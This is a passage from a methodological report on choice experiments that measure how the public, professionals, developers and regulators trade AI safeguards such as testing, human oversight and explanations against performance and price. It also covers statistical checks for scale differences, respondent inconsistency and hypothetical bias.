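The concrete situations give respondents more information to judge by, but make it hard to generalize about the values. Only the drone case directly compares safety and autonomy. Respondents who favored full assistance may have valued autonomy highly or thought the drone was unlikely to hurt anyone. Twenty-two percent of people changed their answer when the options appeared in the other order, so the choice was close for many respondents. Mitic and colleagues found that people chose autonomy more often in two low-stakes situations (54%) than in two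 high-stakes ones (46%), but the situations differed in many other ways.

The drone case is nevertheless the closest of these studies to a choice about misuse and refusals. A conjoint experiment could turn it into measurable attributes:

| Attribute | Possible levels |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests that the assistant helps with | 1, 10 or 50 in 1,000 |
| Harmless requests that it refuses | 1, 10 or 50 in 1,000 |
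| What it does when it refuses | Gives no reason, explains why, offers a safer alternative |

Such a survey could measure how many needless refusals people would accept to prevent one harmful answer. It could also test whether explaining refusals makes them less annoying, which would be an interaction between the second and third attributes. The survey would have to specify the harm, because people may accept very different numbers of refusals to prevent a petty fraud and to prevent a bioweapon attack.

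### Safeguards in medicine and public services

The trade-off between safeguards and performance is more familiar to people in medical AI. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,027 of the 1,678 Danish adults they invited. Each respondent made twelve choices among three AI systems that a hospital might use to diagnose or treat them, or "none of these". The systems varied on six attributes, which the researchers had selected using the literature and two focus groups.

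| Attribute | Share of total importance |
|---|---|
| Whether a physician or the system is responsible for the decision | 46.8% |
| How well anyone can explain the decision | 27.3% |
| Whether someone has tested the system for discrimination | 14.8% |
| How well it performs compared with a physician | 6.6% |
| Whether it diagnoses or plans treatment | 3.0% |
| How severe the disease is | 1.5% |

The Danish survey included only medical AI that performed at least as well as a physician, so respondents never had to accept worse care to get an explanation. Its results therefore do not show that Danes hardly care whether medical AI works. Ploug and colleagues chose this range because they did not expect hospitals to adopt inferior systems, and they acknowledge that including worse levels would probably have increased the importance of performance. Respondents could also interpret the best level,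 "significantly better" than a physician, in very different ways. In the review of health AI experiments, by contrast, effectiveness was most often the leading attribute.

The first two attributes may well interact. As Ploug and colleagues point out, patients who don't understand a system can still rely on a physician who does. Patients might therefore care less about an explanation when a physician is responsible, which would make the two safeguards substitutes. But they might also want the responsible physician to be able to explain the decision, which would make the safeguards complements. The published results include a part-worth for each level but no interaction estimates, so they don't show which is right.

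*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu et al., 2026) is the survey about heartbeat-monitoring smartwatches in which device safety mattered least, though this result is not as bad for safety as it looks. Each of the 340 patients compared 16 pairs of product labels. Regulatory approval, high performance, oversight by a health care provider and a statement of what the AI adds to usual care each made patients 13% to 19% more likely to trust and accept the device.

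The two safety levels were proactive auditing and reactive auditing, so every device had an audit. Approval and provider oversight were either mentioned or absent, which is a much bigger contrast. Some patients may also have taken regulatory approval as evidence that the device was safe. Safety's low ranking therefore shows only that the type of audit made little difference to patients, not that they would accept a device with no audit.

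People's willingness to accept errors also depends on whether the errors would harm them. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan) studied 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The public generally tolerated small losses of accuracy if AI made decisions about welfare benefits faster, but people who claimed benefits were less willing to accept AI. People who didn't claim benefits overestimated claimants' willingness to make this trade, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A survey of the general public would therefore mostly record the views of people the errors would not affect.

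*Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care* (Gibbons, 2025) describes a plan for a more direct test of how much people value procedural safeguards. It concerns programs that help British social workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Respondents learn that, without the program, social workers wrongly close the cases of 10 in every 100 referred children and wrongly investigate another 10. They choose between programs that reduce each kind of error by 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 children. The programs also differ in whether they recommend a decision or make a preliminary one that stands unless a social worker overrides it, and in how much information is available about the program and its predictions for each child.

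Researchers could use these levels to express a safeguard's value as a number of children. For example, the results could show how many more missed cases people would accept in exchange for a program whose workings are public and easy to understand. This is a better measure than "significantly better" performance, and it separates the two kinds of error, which harm different families. Gibbons planned to recruit 2,211 British adults in July and August 2025. The registry entry contains no results, but under the protocol, *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care*, the data will be available after publication.

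The planned analysis allows a person's preferences for different safeguards to be correlated. For example, people who care a lot about transparency may also care a lot about keeping social workers in charge. This correlation differs from an interaction between the two safeguards, though the random assignment of levels would allow Gibbons to estimate both. The sample was large enough to detect main effects of about 3 to 4 percentage points, but an interaction with a two-level attribute would have to be about 6 to 8 points to have the same chance of detection.

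### What the results have in common

People in these studies wanted safety even when it meant giving up something else. Majorities in several countries chose safety laws over innovation laws, and users chose more expensive plans to keep reviewers from seeing their conversations. In medicine and hiring, people also wanted a human to be responsible for decisions that affected them. This pattern is more convincing than any single estimate because the studies used different samples, attributes and models.

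The sizes of the effects are much harder to compare. Safety raised support for an AI law by 12.5 points, and a promise of no human review made users 11.6 points more likely to choose a plan. The similarity between these figures isn't meaningful, because each depends on the mix of profiles in its survey, and the surveys asked about different kinds of choices, a law for everybody and a personal subscription.

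| Study | What people chose | What they could give up for a safeguard | Attribute interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Governing Artificial Intelligence* | AI laws | Innovation, in an unspecified amount | Small |
| Zou | Assistant plans | Dollars a month | Not in the model |
| Mitic and colleagues | Responses to a user | Another value, in one situation | Impossible to estimate |
| Ploug and colleagues | Medical AI systems | Performance above a physician's | None in the published results |
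| *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care* | Programs for social workers | Fewer errors, in children per 100 | No results yet |

Only Zou's survey includes price as an attribute, so only its results can be expressed in dollars. "Safety" refers to the aim of a law in one study, the type of audit in another and a cautious answer in a third.

The same differences make it risky to generalize about interactions. Additive models worked fairly well in both the law experiment and the AI hiring experiment, but neither included two safeguards that may prevent the same failures, such as independent testing and human approval. None of these experiments varied the probability of a catastrophe, so regulators can't use them to estimate how much delay or lost usefulness people would accept to reduce that risk. Researchers could make future results comparable by including one safeguard, with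 identical wording and levels, in surveys about several kinds of AI and measuring its value against the same drawback each time.

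## Comparing developers, regulators and users

A rule that requires independent testing of AI agents affects the developers who pay for the tests, the regulators who enforce the rule and the users who rely on the results. A choice experiment could show whether these groups weigh independent testing differently, because all three can choose between the same profiles. But an analyst can't compare the groups' part-worths directly, because these also depend on how consistently each group answers.

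### Double the utilities, identical trade-offs

In a hypothetical survey, users and AI developers choose between office agents. The users' utilities are the same as in the running example, and the developers' utilities are exactly double.

| | Users | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent test, without human approval | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Human approval, without a test | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Incident log | 0.4 | 0.8 |
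| Interaction of test and approval | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Each dollar of monthly price | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Willingness to pay for the test alone | $20 | $20 |
| Interaction in dollars | −$12.50 | −$12.50 |
| AMCE of the test | 10.7 points | 14.8 points |

The two groups would make exactly the same trade-offs, and the developers may just have answered more consistently. An analyst who read only the first five rows might instead conclude that developers value every safeguard more, mind the price more and see more overlap between testing and human approval. Switching to AMCEs doesn't help, since the developers' AMCE is also larger.

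Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, warned marketing researchers that two groups with the same preferences can have different coefficients if the random part of utility varies more in one group than in the other. If one group has a quarter of the other's variance, its coefficients are twice as large.

Differences in consistency can't explain all the differences between groups. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, elite respondents had a weaker preference for safety than others but a stronger preference for government rules. Greater consistency would have strengthened both preferences.

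The invented results could also arise if developers cared twice as much as users about everything and were just as erratic. The choices would look the same if developers were instead more consistent, so the experiment shows what each group would trade but not which group cares more. This is a problem for anyone who wants to combine the groups' preferences into one verdict.

### Comparing ratios and testing for equal tastes

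The simplest way to handle differences in scale between groups is to compare ratios such as willingness to pay, because scale cancels out. But willingness to pay is only comparable if price matters similarly to each group. Suppose officials have the same part-worths as users for the safeguards but react only half as strongly to price, because the money isn't theirs. They would appear willing to pay $40 for the test and $50 for human approval, double what users would pay, even though both groups value the test 80% as much as approval. Analysts should therefore also compare ratios that don't involve money.

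Another remedy is to estimate how consistent one group is relative to the other, and test whether their tastes are otherwise equal. The test has three steps:

1. Fit a separate logit to each group. With five coefficients per group, this gives ten estimates.
2. Fit one logit to both groups, with the same five coefficients for everyone and a single number that multiplies all of them for the second group. This gives six estimates.
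3. Compare the log-likelihoods. If tastes are equal, twice the difference should rarely exceed 9.49, the 5% threshold for four fewer estimates.

If the separate models had log-likelihoods of −620 and −480, which sum to −1,100, and the joint model had −1,102, twice the difference would be 4. The analyst would have no good evidence that tastes differ. They could then fix the multiplier at 1 and see how much worse the joint model fits. If its log-likelihood fell to −1,112, twice the difference would be 20, far above the threshold of 3.84 for one estimate, so the groups would differ in consistency.

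Plotting one group's coefficients against the other's is a useful check. If the groups have the same tastes, the points will lie near a straight line through the origin, and the slope of that line is the relative scale. The groups may value a safeguard differently if its point is far from the line.

A non-significant difference between groups doesn't prove that their tastes are equal, especially if one group has only 50 people. To claim that developers and users value a safeguard about equally, a researcher needs an equivalence test on the difference in willingness to pay.

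### When the reference level creates the difference

AMCEs have another problem when an attribute has three or more levels. Each AMCE compares a level with the reference level, so a difference between two groups' AMCEs also depends on how each group views the reference level. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2020) therefore recommend comparing marginal means. A level's marginal mean is the share of profiles with that level that respondents chose.

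Here is an invented example about who tests an agent before release:

| Tester | Marginal mean, users | Marginal mean, developers |
|---|---|---|
| The company itself | 35% | 45% |
| An independent laboratory | 60% | 70% |
| A government agency | 55% | 35% |

The AMCE of an independent laboratory is 25 points in both groups when the company is the reference level, so users and developers seem to agree about laboratories. When the government agency is the reference level, the laboratory's AMCE is 5 points among users and 35 among developers. Both calculations are correct, but a reader who sees only one could easily misunderstand the disagreement. The marginal means show that developers choose laboratory-tested agents more often than users do, and government-tested agents much less often.

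Researchers can also test all the levels at once, by comparing a regression that lets the effects differ between groups with one that doesn't. The result is the same whichever level is the reference.

Marginal means still depend on scale. In the first example, users chose 55.4% of the tested agents and developers chose 57.4%, although their trade-offs were identical. In a forced choice between two profiles, the marginal means for an attribute average 50% when its levels appear equally often, so they can't show that one group dislikes all the options. They also depend on the mix of profiles, so both groups need to see the same mix.

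### Modeling disagreement within a group

"Developers" and "users" are broad categories, and people within each may differ from one another more than the group averages differ. Researchers mostly use three models to study this variation, all of which need several choices from each person.

The mixed logit assumes that part-worths vary between people according to a distribution, usually the normal, and estimates its mean and spread. The computer does the following:

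1. It draws a set of part-worths at random from a trial distribution.
2. It calculates how likely a person with those part-worths would be to make all the choices that one respondent made, by multiplying the logit probabilities of the separate choices.
3. It repeats this for many draws and averages the results.
4. It does the same for every respondent, then adjusts the distribution until the observed choices are as likely as possible.

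If the test's part-worth is normally distributed with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the model implies that about 16% of buyers would prefer an untested agent. But a normal distribution always puts some people below zero, so this group may exist only because the researcher chose that distribution.

A latent class model instead assumes a few types of people, called classes, each with its own part-worths. The software starts with a guess about the classes and calculates the probability that each respondent belongs to each one. It then re-estimates each class's part-worths, giving more weight to the respondents who probably belong to it, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. Researchers fit models with different numbers of classes and usually choose among them using a measure such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit but penalizes extra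 parameters.

Hierarchical Bayes estimates part-worths for each individual. The computer starts with rough estimates of the average part-worths in the population and their spread. For each person, it tries slightly different part-worths and tends to keep them if they fit that person's choices well and aren't too unusual for the population. It then updates the population average and spread, and repeats the cycle thousands of times. The later rounds provide the estimates and their uncertainty.

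This method pulls the estimates for people with few or erratic answers towards the average. Suppose a developer's choices suggest a part-worth of 2.0 for the test, with a standard error of 1.0, while part-worths across the population have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The combined estimate is about 1.04. If 20 developers answer alongside 2,000 users and the model has one average for everybody, the estimates will make developers look more like users than they are. Giving each group its own average avoids this.

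These models can also expose false interactions between attributes. In the earlier example, half of the buyers valued both safeguards and half valued neither. Given enough choices from each person, a model with two classes would separate these groups, and the false interaction would shrink towards zero. However, the buyers with zero part-worths could equally be people who answered at random, so the groups may again differ in consistency rather than taste.

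*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes researchers' disagreement over how much of the variation between people is in scale, or how consistently they choose, and develops a model in which both tastes and scale can vary. Other researchers sort people into classes by both. *Prioritising health service innovation investments using public preferences* reports three classes with different tastes and two levels of consistency. The largest class had a coefficient of 2.0 for helping people with cancer, compared with 0.6 in the next largest. All three classes had the same cost coefficient, so the gap means the largest class would pay more for this help. Without a shared coefficient, it's hard to tell whether such a gap reflects taste or consistency.

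### Radiotherapy staff and the public

Two Australian studies by the same team seem ideal for comparing professionals with the people their work affects. Lewandowska, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in radiation therapy treatment planning*, surveyed 82 professionals who plan cancer treatment, about half of them radiation therapists. For *Preferences for Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Therapy Treatment*, the team surveyed 533 members of the public. But the attributes hardly match:

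| Topic | Professionals | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Outlining healthy organs: worse than, equal to or better than by hand | Telling cancer from healthy tissue: four levels |
| Oversight | Clinician signs off, or AI acts alone | Doctors approve treatment, or AI plans and delivers it alone |
| Time | Staff time per plan: 30 minutes longer to 60 minutes shorter | Wait for treatment: 10 days longer to 15 days shorter |
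| Explanations | None, basic or in-depth | Not included |
| Links to other software | Separate or integrated | Not included |
| Cost to the patient | Not included | Nothing to $100 extra per visit |
| Use of patient data | Not included | With or without consent, images only or also health records |

*Valuing Digital Health* (Lewandowska, 2026), the doctoral thesis that contains both studies, explains that the differences were deliberate, so that each group would judge features relevant to it. That is reasonable if each study stands alone, but oversight is the only attribute that is nearly the same in both. Even for oversight, the autonomous system in the public's study also delivers the radiation, which may be more frightening than a system that only plans it.

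In the mixed logit, the average coefficient for an autonomous system was −0.84 among professionals and −0.36 among the public. The difference may reflect more consistent answers from professionals rather than a stronger dislike of autonomy. Dividing by the coefficient of a shared attribute would remove this effect of scale, but the studies have no suitable one, since one used minutes of staff time and the other used days of waiting for cancer treatment.

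Dividing each group's average part-worth by its standard deviation removes scale. If part-worths are normally distributed, about 29% of the professionals and 33% of the public would prefer an autonomous system, so the groups are almost alike on this measure.

The latent class models gave a different result, splitting the professionals into two classes. The larger class (74%) cared about saving time and had little objection to autonomy (−0.17, not significantly different from zero). The other 26% strongly preferred oversight to autonomy (−1.20) and wanted in-depth explanations, while time savings had no significant effect on their choices. A difference in scale can't explain the split, because the second class had larger coefficients for oversight and explanations but smaller ones for accuracy and time.

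The researchers found four classes among the public. One, with 7% of respondents, had a coefficient of −3.00 for autonomy, while the other three had coefficients between −0.11 and −0.17. That small class accounts for nearly two-thirds of the public's average dislike of autonomy. A class containing 7% of the professionals would have had six members, too few for the model to detect.

No class in either group preferred autonomous systems, although the mixed logit implies that around three in ten people would. For the public data, the mixed logit has the better BIC, while the four-class model has a slightly better Akaike information criterion. These results don't justify a hospital assuming that three in ten of its patients would welcome an AI system working alone.

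The public study's other estimates are less reliable. One table in the thesis implies that people preferred AI that sometimes misses cancer to AI as accurate as clinicians, probably because of a labeling error. Reviewers have quoted $79 as the value of human oversight, but the thesis interprets this figure as a preference for autonomous systems, although participants' choices show the opposite. These dollar values are too unreliable to use for comparing groups.

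The study's comparison of women and men is a useful example of checking for scale, and the check works even if some labels are wrong. Women's coefficients for accuracy were 35% to 51% larger than men's, and their coefficient for autonomy was 58% larger. If women had only answered more consistently, their coefficients for cost and waiting time would have been larger by a similar proportion. But the coefficient for a wait ten days shorter was almost the same (0.47 for women and 0.48 for men), as were most of the cost coefficients. Women therefore seem to have given more weight to accuracy and oversight relative to time and money. Lewandowska concludes that preferences were consistent across gender, which is true of their direction but not of their relative strength.

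The professionals would have spent 43 extra minutes per plan to improve accuracy, but they would have needed to save 111 minutes per plan to accept a reduction. The larger figure is an extrapolation, because no two systems in the survey differed by more than 90 minutes. Even so, the gap suggests that losing accuracy matters to them more than gaining it. They would also have spent almost an extra hour per plan to get a basic explanation. Both studies were designed to estimate main effects, so neither shows whether professionals or patients care less about explanations when a clinician signs off.

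### Other professionals who use AI

In an earlier study, radiologists seemed to value speed over quality. *Physicians' preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools* (von Wedel and Hagist, 2022) reports a survey of 114 German radiologists, each of whom chose ten times between two AI tools, with the option of choosing neither. Time savings accounted for 38% of total importance and quality for 22%.

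The published values of €2.46 per scan for the largest time saving and €1.51 for better quality are effects-coded, so they measure each level against the attribute's average. Going from a diagnosis that is 10% faster to one that is 50% faster was worth €5.16 per scan, and going from equal to better quality was worth €3.01.

The radiologists chose only between tools that were at least as good as they were, so neither figure shows that they would accept worse diagnoses to save time. The researchers had considered a "worse" quality level but removed it because the experts who tried the survey avoided every tool that had it. Like the Australian results, these findings suggest that professionals first require adequate accuracy and then care a great deal about their workload.

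Radiologists who managed a budget also reacted more strongly to price. By the model's estimates, their colleagues would pay about 56% more for the same feature. Only the price coefficient could differ between the two groups in the model, so it can't be used to test whether budget holders were more consistent in general. Von Wedel and Hagist add that German outpatient practices earn more by treating more patients but get little reward for better care. The preference for speed may partly reflect how the health system pays radiologists.

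Researchers who write systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question, face a similar decision about using AI to screen studies. In *The introduction and adoption of artificial intelligence in systematic literature reviews* (2025), 187 professionals compared tools that differed in their role in screening, their sensitivity (the share of relevant studies they find), how much work they save, and the skill and training they require. Respondents were more likely to adopt a tool if it reduced workload, but the paper concludes that tools should assist human reviewers and not replace them.

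In that study, people with more experience in their profession were less likely to adopt a tool that required expert skill, while people with more published reviews were more likely to adopt AI. More than half of the respondents were unfamiliar with AI, so their professional experience did not imply expertise in AI. A survey of AI developers should record what each respondent works on, since an engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities may value a safeguard differently from someone who sells subscriptions.

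### Asking every group about the same attributes

The best precedent for comparing developers, regulators and users is a health care study. In *Comparing patients' and other stakeholders' preferences for outcomes of integrated care*, Rutten-van Mölken, Karimi and colleagues (2020) surveyed 5,122 people in eight European countries, including patients with several chronic illnesses, informal caregivers, health professionals, payers such as insurers, and policymakers. Each person made 18 choices between two care programs described by the same eight outcomes, such as physical functioning, enjoyment of life and total cost.

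The researchers gave each respondent a separate scale parameter, then estimated the ratio of each group's weight on an outcome to the patients' weight. A ratio of 1 meant no difference. They also reported each outcome's share of total importance, which does not depend on how consistent a group's choices were overall.

Patients and most other groups put enjoyment of life first or second in every country. Professionals differed from patients more often than any other group did, giving less weight to physical functioning in five countries and more to person-centered care in four. Payers and policymakers cared more about cost than patients did, but even they gave it relatively little weight. If the same holds for AI, asking professionals what users want would be a poor substitute for asking users, and regulators may care less about cost than people expect.

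After about 50 responses from each group in a country, the team updated the choice tasks separately for that group. This makes the logit estimates more precise, but the groups may then see different mixes of profiles, so it is better to avoid this step in studies that will compare AMCEs or marginal means.

For AI agents, all three groups could choose between profiles that vary in testing, approval, logging and price, and answer the same question, such as which agent a small office should buy. If a study instead asked users what they would buy and regulators what they would permit, any difference in their answers could come from the groups or from the questions.

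### Why developers and regulators are hard to survey

No choice experiment on safety trade-offs in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) seems to have surveyed AI developers, machine-learning researchers or regulators. The health AI experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed didn't include these groups either. Claims about how developers' trade-offs differ from users' therefore have no direct support from choice experiments.

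One obstacle to comparing these groups is that some are small. Suppose all 40 members of a regulator's AI unit complete 12 tasks each. After adjusting for repeated answers as before, their 480 choices are equivalent to about 310 independent ones. That is enough to detect the average effect of the independent test in the running example, which takes about 280, but far too few to detect its interaction with human approval, which takes 1,300. Surveying the whole unit ensures that the sample represents it, but individual choices are still partly random. Detecting the interaction with a survey that varied only the test, with human approval either present or absent in both agents, would take about 70 people, so several agencies would have to take part.

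Reaching busy specialists is also slow. The Australian team contacted professionals through their associations, at two conferences and with 277 individual emails. In about three months, 137 people started the survey, 112 reached the choice tasks and 82 finished them. An online panel supplied all 533 members of the public in three days. The professionals received no payment, so those with strong opinions about AI were probably more likely to take part. The radiologists in the German sample were about 1% of the country's total, and 46% of the sample already used AI tools.

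Recruiting through employers might bring in more developers, but a company could choose which employees receive the link, and staff may worry that their manager will see their answers. Recruiting through professional associations and conferences is safer. Researchers would also need to avoid publishing results for groups so small that colleagues could identify a respondent.

Some respondents may answer strategically. A developer who expects the results to influence regulation has a reason to reject every independently tested agent, even if they would buy one. If developers privately had the same preferences as users, 69% would choose a tested agent over an otherwise identical untested one when neither has human approval. If a fifth of them always chose the untested agent to discourage regulation, the observed share would fall to 55%, and the test's estimated part-worth would drop from 0.8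 to 0.2. A latent class model might find this group, but it couldn't distinguish them from people who sincerely dislike independent tests. Regulators could overstate their preference for tested agents to justify stricter rules or a larger budget.

Respondents may also be unsure whose preferences to report. An official may personally want every agent tested but work for an agency with no legal power to require testing. Rutten-van Mölken and colleagues told respondents which perspective to take, but acknowledged that professionals and policymakers, many of whom are also patients or caregivers, might find it hard to separate those roles from their professional one.

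An AI survey could measure this difference by randomly assigning half of the officials to choose for themselves and half to choose on behalf of their agency. If the two halves made different trade-offs, that would show that regulators' preferences depend on the role in which they answer. Developers could answer the same two versions, for themselves and for their company. With only 40 officials, however, each half would have 20 people, so the survey could detect only a very large difference.

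## Checking whether survey choices can be trusted

A buyer may choose Agent A because she values its independent test, or because it was on the left and she wanted to finish the survey. Her recorded choice is the same either way. Researchers can often tell these reasons apart across many respondents, but most of the checks need an extra question or a second version of the survey, so researchers have to plan them in advance.

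### Random answers

Suppose 69 of 100 buyers prefer the tested agent, but each buyer has a 15% chance of choosing the agent they don't prefer because they are careless or misread the table. About 10 of the 69 then choose the untested agent, and about 5 of the other 31 choose the tested one. The tested agent's share falls from 69% to 63%, and the estimated part-worth of testing falls from 0.80 to 0.55. Random mistakes pull the result toward an even split because the larger group makes more of them.

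Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, measure these mistakes by repeating the first task at the end of the survey, with the two profiles in swapped positions. A respondent gives the same answer twice if both answers are right or both are wrong. If τ is the chance of a wrong answer and A is the share of respondents who choose the same profile both times, then

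A = (1 − τ)² + τ², and therefore 1 − 2τ = √(2A − 1)

Mistakes multiply every AMCE by 1 − 2τ, so dividing the estimate by √(2A − 1) corrects it.

The team reran eight published political science studies with new respondents. The new AMCEs closely matched the originals, with a median correlation of 0.9 within studies. But on average only 77% of respondents gave the same answer to the repeated task. By the formula, about 13% of answers were wrong, and the corrected AMCEs are about 36% larger. A study can replicate well and still underestimate every effect because the new respondents make as many mistakes as the old ones.

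Removing people who fail an attention check isn't enough, since Clayton and colleagues had already done that. They recommend the repeated task for new surveys, and none of their 9,472 respondents reported noticing it. For existing data, they measure how often people give the same answer in pairs of tasks that differ on seven attributes, six, five and so on, then extrapolate to identical pairs. The resulting estimate was close to the direct measurement in all eight studies.

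The correction assumes that mistakes are unrelated to what people prefer. The team used 48 pairs of news articles to test whether mistakes depend on the profiles and found no systematic pattern. But a logit model predicts more inconsistency when two options are almost equally good, and with only about 50 to 100 answers per pair, the test could have missed moderate differences.

Whether to use the corrected share also depends on what the researcher wants to know. Suppose every buyer wavers and chooses the tested agent 69% of the time. Only 57% will then give the same answer twice (0.69² + 0.31²), and the formula will give a corrected share of 100%, since all the buyers lean towards the tested agent. That is a reasonable measure of which agent they prefer. But if they waver just as much when they shop, a vendor forecasting sales should use 69%.

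Differences in consistency can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose 70% of users and 90% of developers repeat their answer, and the test's AMCE is 10 points among users and 12 among developers. Developers seem to care more about the test, but the corrected AMCEs are 15.8 points for users and 13.4 for developers. In the eight replications, the correction enlarged about 82% of the differences between groups, reduced about 12% and reversed about 5%. Researchers therefore need to measure consistency separately in each group.

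Random answers shrink estimated interactions too, which makes it easier for a study to pass an equivalence test. In the AI hiring experiment, the 90% confidence interval for how the appeal's effect changed with the error rate was −2.0 to 2.2 points. If 15% of answers were wrong, the corrected interval would be about −2.9 to 3.1. That is still within the ±5-point bound, so random answers of this kind probably don't explain the result.

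### Favoring a position or a single attribute

When the order of the two profiles is randomized, respondents should choose the first one about half the time. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey of AI laws, they chose it 55.8% of the time, as would happen if about 12% of respondents always picked the first law and the rest had no such habit. Those respondents would shrink every average marginal component effect (AMCE) by about 12%. The bias would be worse if the researchers had always put the safety law first, because the habit would then look like a preference for safety. Randomizing the order prevents that confusion, and adding a constant for the first position to the model measures the habit.

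Some respondents choose the option in the same position every time. In *Does fare communication format matter?* (2026), an experiment on public transport, 11.3% of respondents picked the same option in all eight tasks, although the main estimates barely changed in a check for this. Researchers should report results with and without such respondents. Dropping them automatically is risky when a position always has the same meaning, because someone who always picks "neither" may not want an AI agent.

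Other respondents read only part of the table. *From Prompts to Preferences* warns that the tabular format can lead people to focus on one or two prominent attributes. This especially distorts estimates of interactions. If 23% of the invented buyers ignored the test and 23% ignored human approval, independently of each other, only 59% would consider both. The test's average part-worth without approval would fall from 0.80 to 0.62, but the average interaction would shrink proportionally more, from −0.5 to −0.3.

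Ignoring an attribute is hard to distinguish from caring little about it. Researchers can fit a latent class model in which some classes have a part-worth of zero for the attribute, but the estimated share of people who ignore it depends on the model. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) used a flexible version and found that about 23% of people ignored waiting times and nobody ignored the other attributes. Studies with more restrictive models had reported much higher rates, partly because those models counted people with weak preferences as ignoring the attribute.

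A survey can also draw attention to attributes that people would overlook in real life. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) points out that people given only a candidate's age and gender will concentrate on those. An office buyer might never open the web page where a vendor publishes its incident log, but a survey shows her the log in every task. A researcher could test this by making half the respondents click a link to see the log.

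### Ignoring the size of a risk

Respondents may also notice that an agent makes fewer serious errors without considering how many fewer. Suppose buyers would pay $10 a month to reduce serious errors from 2 to 1 in 10,000 tasks, and $12 a month to reduce them from 9 to 1. The second reduction is eight times as large, but buyers would pay only 20% more for it. An analyst would value each avoided error at $10 in the first case and $1.50 in the second, so the result would depend mostly on which error levels the survey included.

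If every error costs an office about the same, willingness to pay for small reductions should be roughly proportional to their size. As with price, researchers can check this by estimating a separate part-worth for each level. For a stricter check, they can show each person only one size of reduction and vary that size between people. Someone who sees all the levels can work out that a reduction of 8 should be worth more than a reduction of 1, even if neither number means much to her, but someone who sees only one has to judge its size without that comparison.

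Pictures, a constant denominator, and a practice question about the numbers may help people take the size of a risk reduction into account. If their answers still don't vary with its size, the researcher can report what people would pay for the reduction they saw, but shouldn't convert it into a value per error. This matters most for catastrophes. If people would pay $10 to eliminate a risk of 1 in 1,000 and also $10 to eliminate a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, the implied values of preventing the same disaster differ by a factor of a thousand.

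### Choices without consequences

Respondents in a typical choice experiment don't have to pay for the agent they pick. Hypothetical bias is the difference between estimates from such choices and estimates from more realistic ones. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed 57 articles that compared the two. Health studies often found little bias, studies of consumer goods and transport usually found a significant amount, and results from environmental studies were mixed.

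The bias affects some results more than others. Many studies overstated how many people would buy anything, or what they would pay for it in total, but estimated the trade-offs between attributes fairly accurately once they accounted for scale. In the earlier example, 26% of the invented buyers chose neither Agent A nor Agent B. If the utility of buying nothing were 0 in a real purchase, instead of −1.0 as in the survey, 49% would choose neither. The odds of choosing one agent over the other would stay the same, and the test would still be worth $20 on an agent without human approval.

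Moral choices may be an exception. Haghani and colleagues describe experiments in which people overstated their willingness to pay for a wildlife campaign but not for a voucher. One explanation is that people enjoy seeing themselves as generous, and a hypothetical donation lets them do so for free. Supporting a safety law to protect strangers is more like donating to wildlife than like an ordinary purchase, such as an office buying a test to protect its own money. Surveys about safety laws may therefore overstate what people would sacrifice.

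In a companion paper with the same title, Haghani and colleagues reviewed remedies for the bias. Some are used before people make their choices, such as "cheap talk" (a warning that people tend to overstate what they would pay), an oath to answer honestly, or a reminder of the respondent's budget. Others are used afterwards, such as asking people how certain they are of their choices. These remedies usually reduced the bias, and the reviewers recommend that every choice experiment use at least one. Telling people that the results will influence a real decision can also help, but researchers should do so only when it is true.

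The most direct remedy is to give some choices real consequences. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, knowing that an AI agent would use their answers to make similar choices for them and that the outcome might determine their bonus. A vendor could give some respondents a month's subscription to an agent they had chosen and deduct its price from their payment.

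### A test against real votes

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with details such as each applicant's age, sex, education, origin and language skills, then voted in secret. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) compared these votes with a 2014 survey of 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities. Each respondent took the survey in one of five formats and judged hypothetical applicants described by the same attributes. The main analysis was limited to respondents aged 30 or older who said they had voted in such referendums.

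In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia had a rejection rate about 15 to 19 percentage points higher than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The best survey format, which showed two applicants side by side and let respondents accept or reject each one, reproduced this penalty almost exactly. Its 21 estimated effects differed from the real ones by 2 points on average and 9 at most. That average overstates the survey's accuracy because many of the real effects were close to zero. A better measure is the correlation between the rejection rates predicted from the survey and those predicted from the real votes, which was 0.75.

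Two other results are less encouraging for AI surveys. When respondents had to choose one of the two applicants, as in the experiments on AI laws and AI hiring, the average difference doubled to 4 points, and the largest rose to 21. When students and staff at a Zurich university answered this forced-choice version, their answers largely failed to show the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslavian applicants. An otherwise good survey can therefore give wrong results if its respondents are unlike the people it is meant to represent, which is a reason to distrust studies that use a convenient online panel to represent office buyers or regulators.

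The survey also failed to predict how many applicants voters would reject. The side-by-side format predicted 21%, but voters rejected 37%. This fits the pattern in Haghani and colleagues' review, where estimates of trade-offs were more reliable than estimates of totals.

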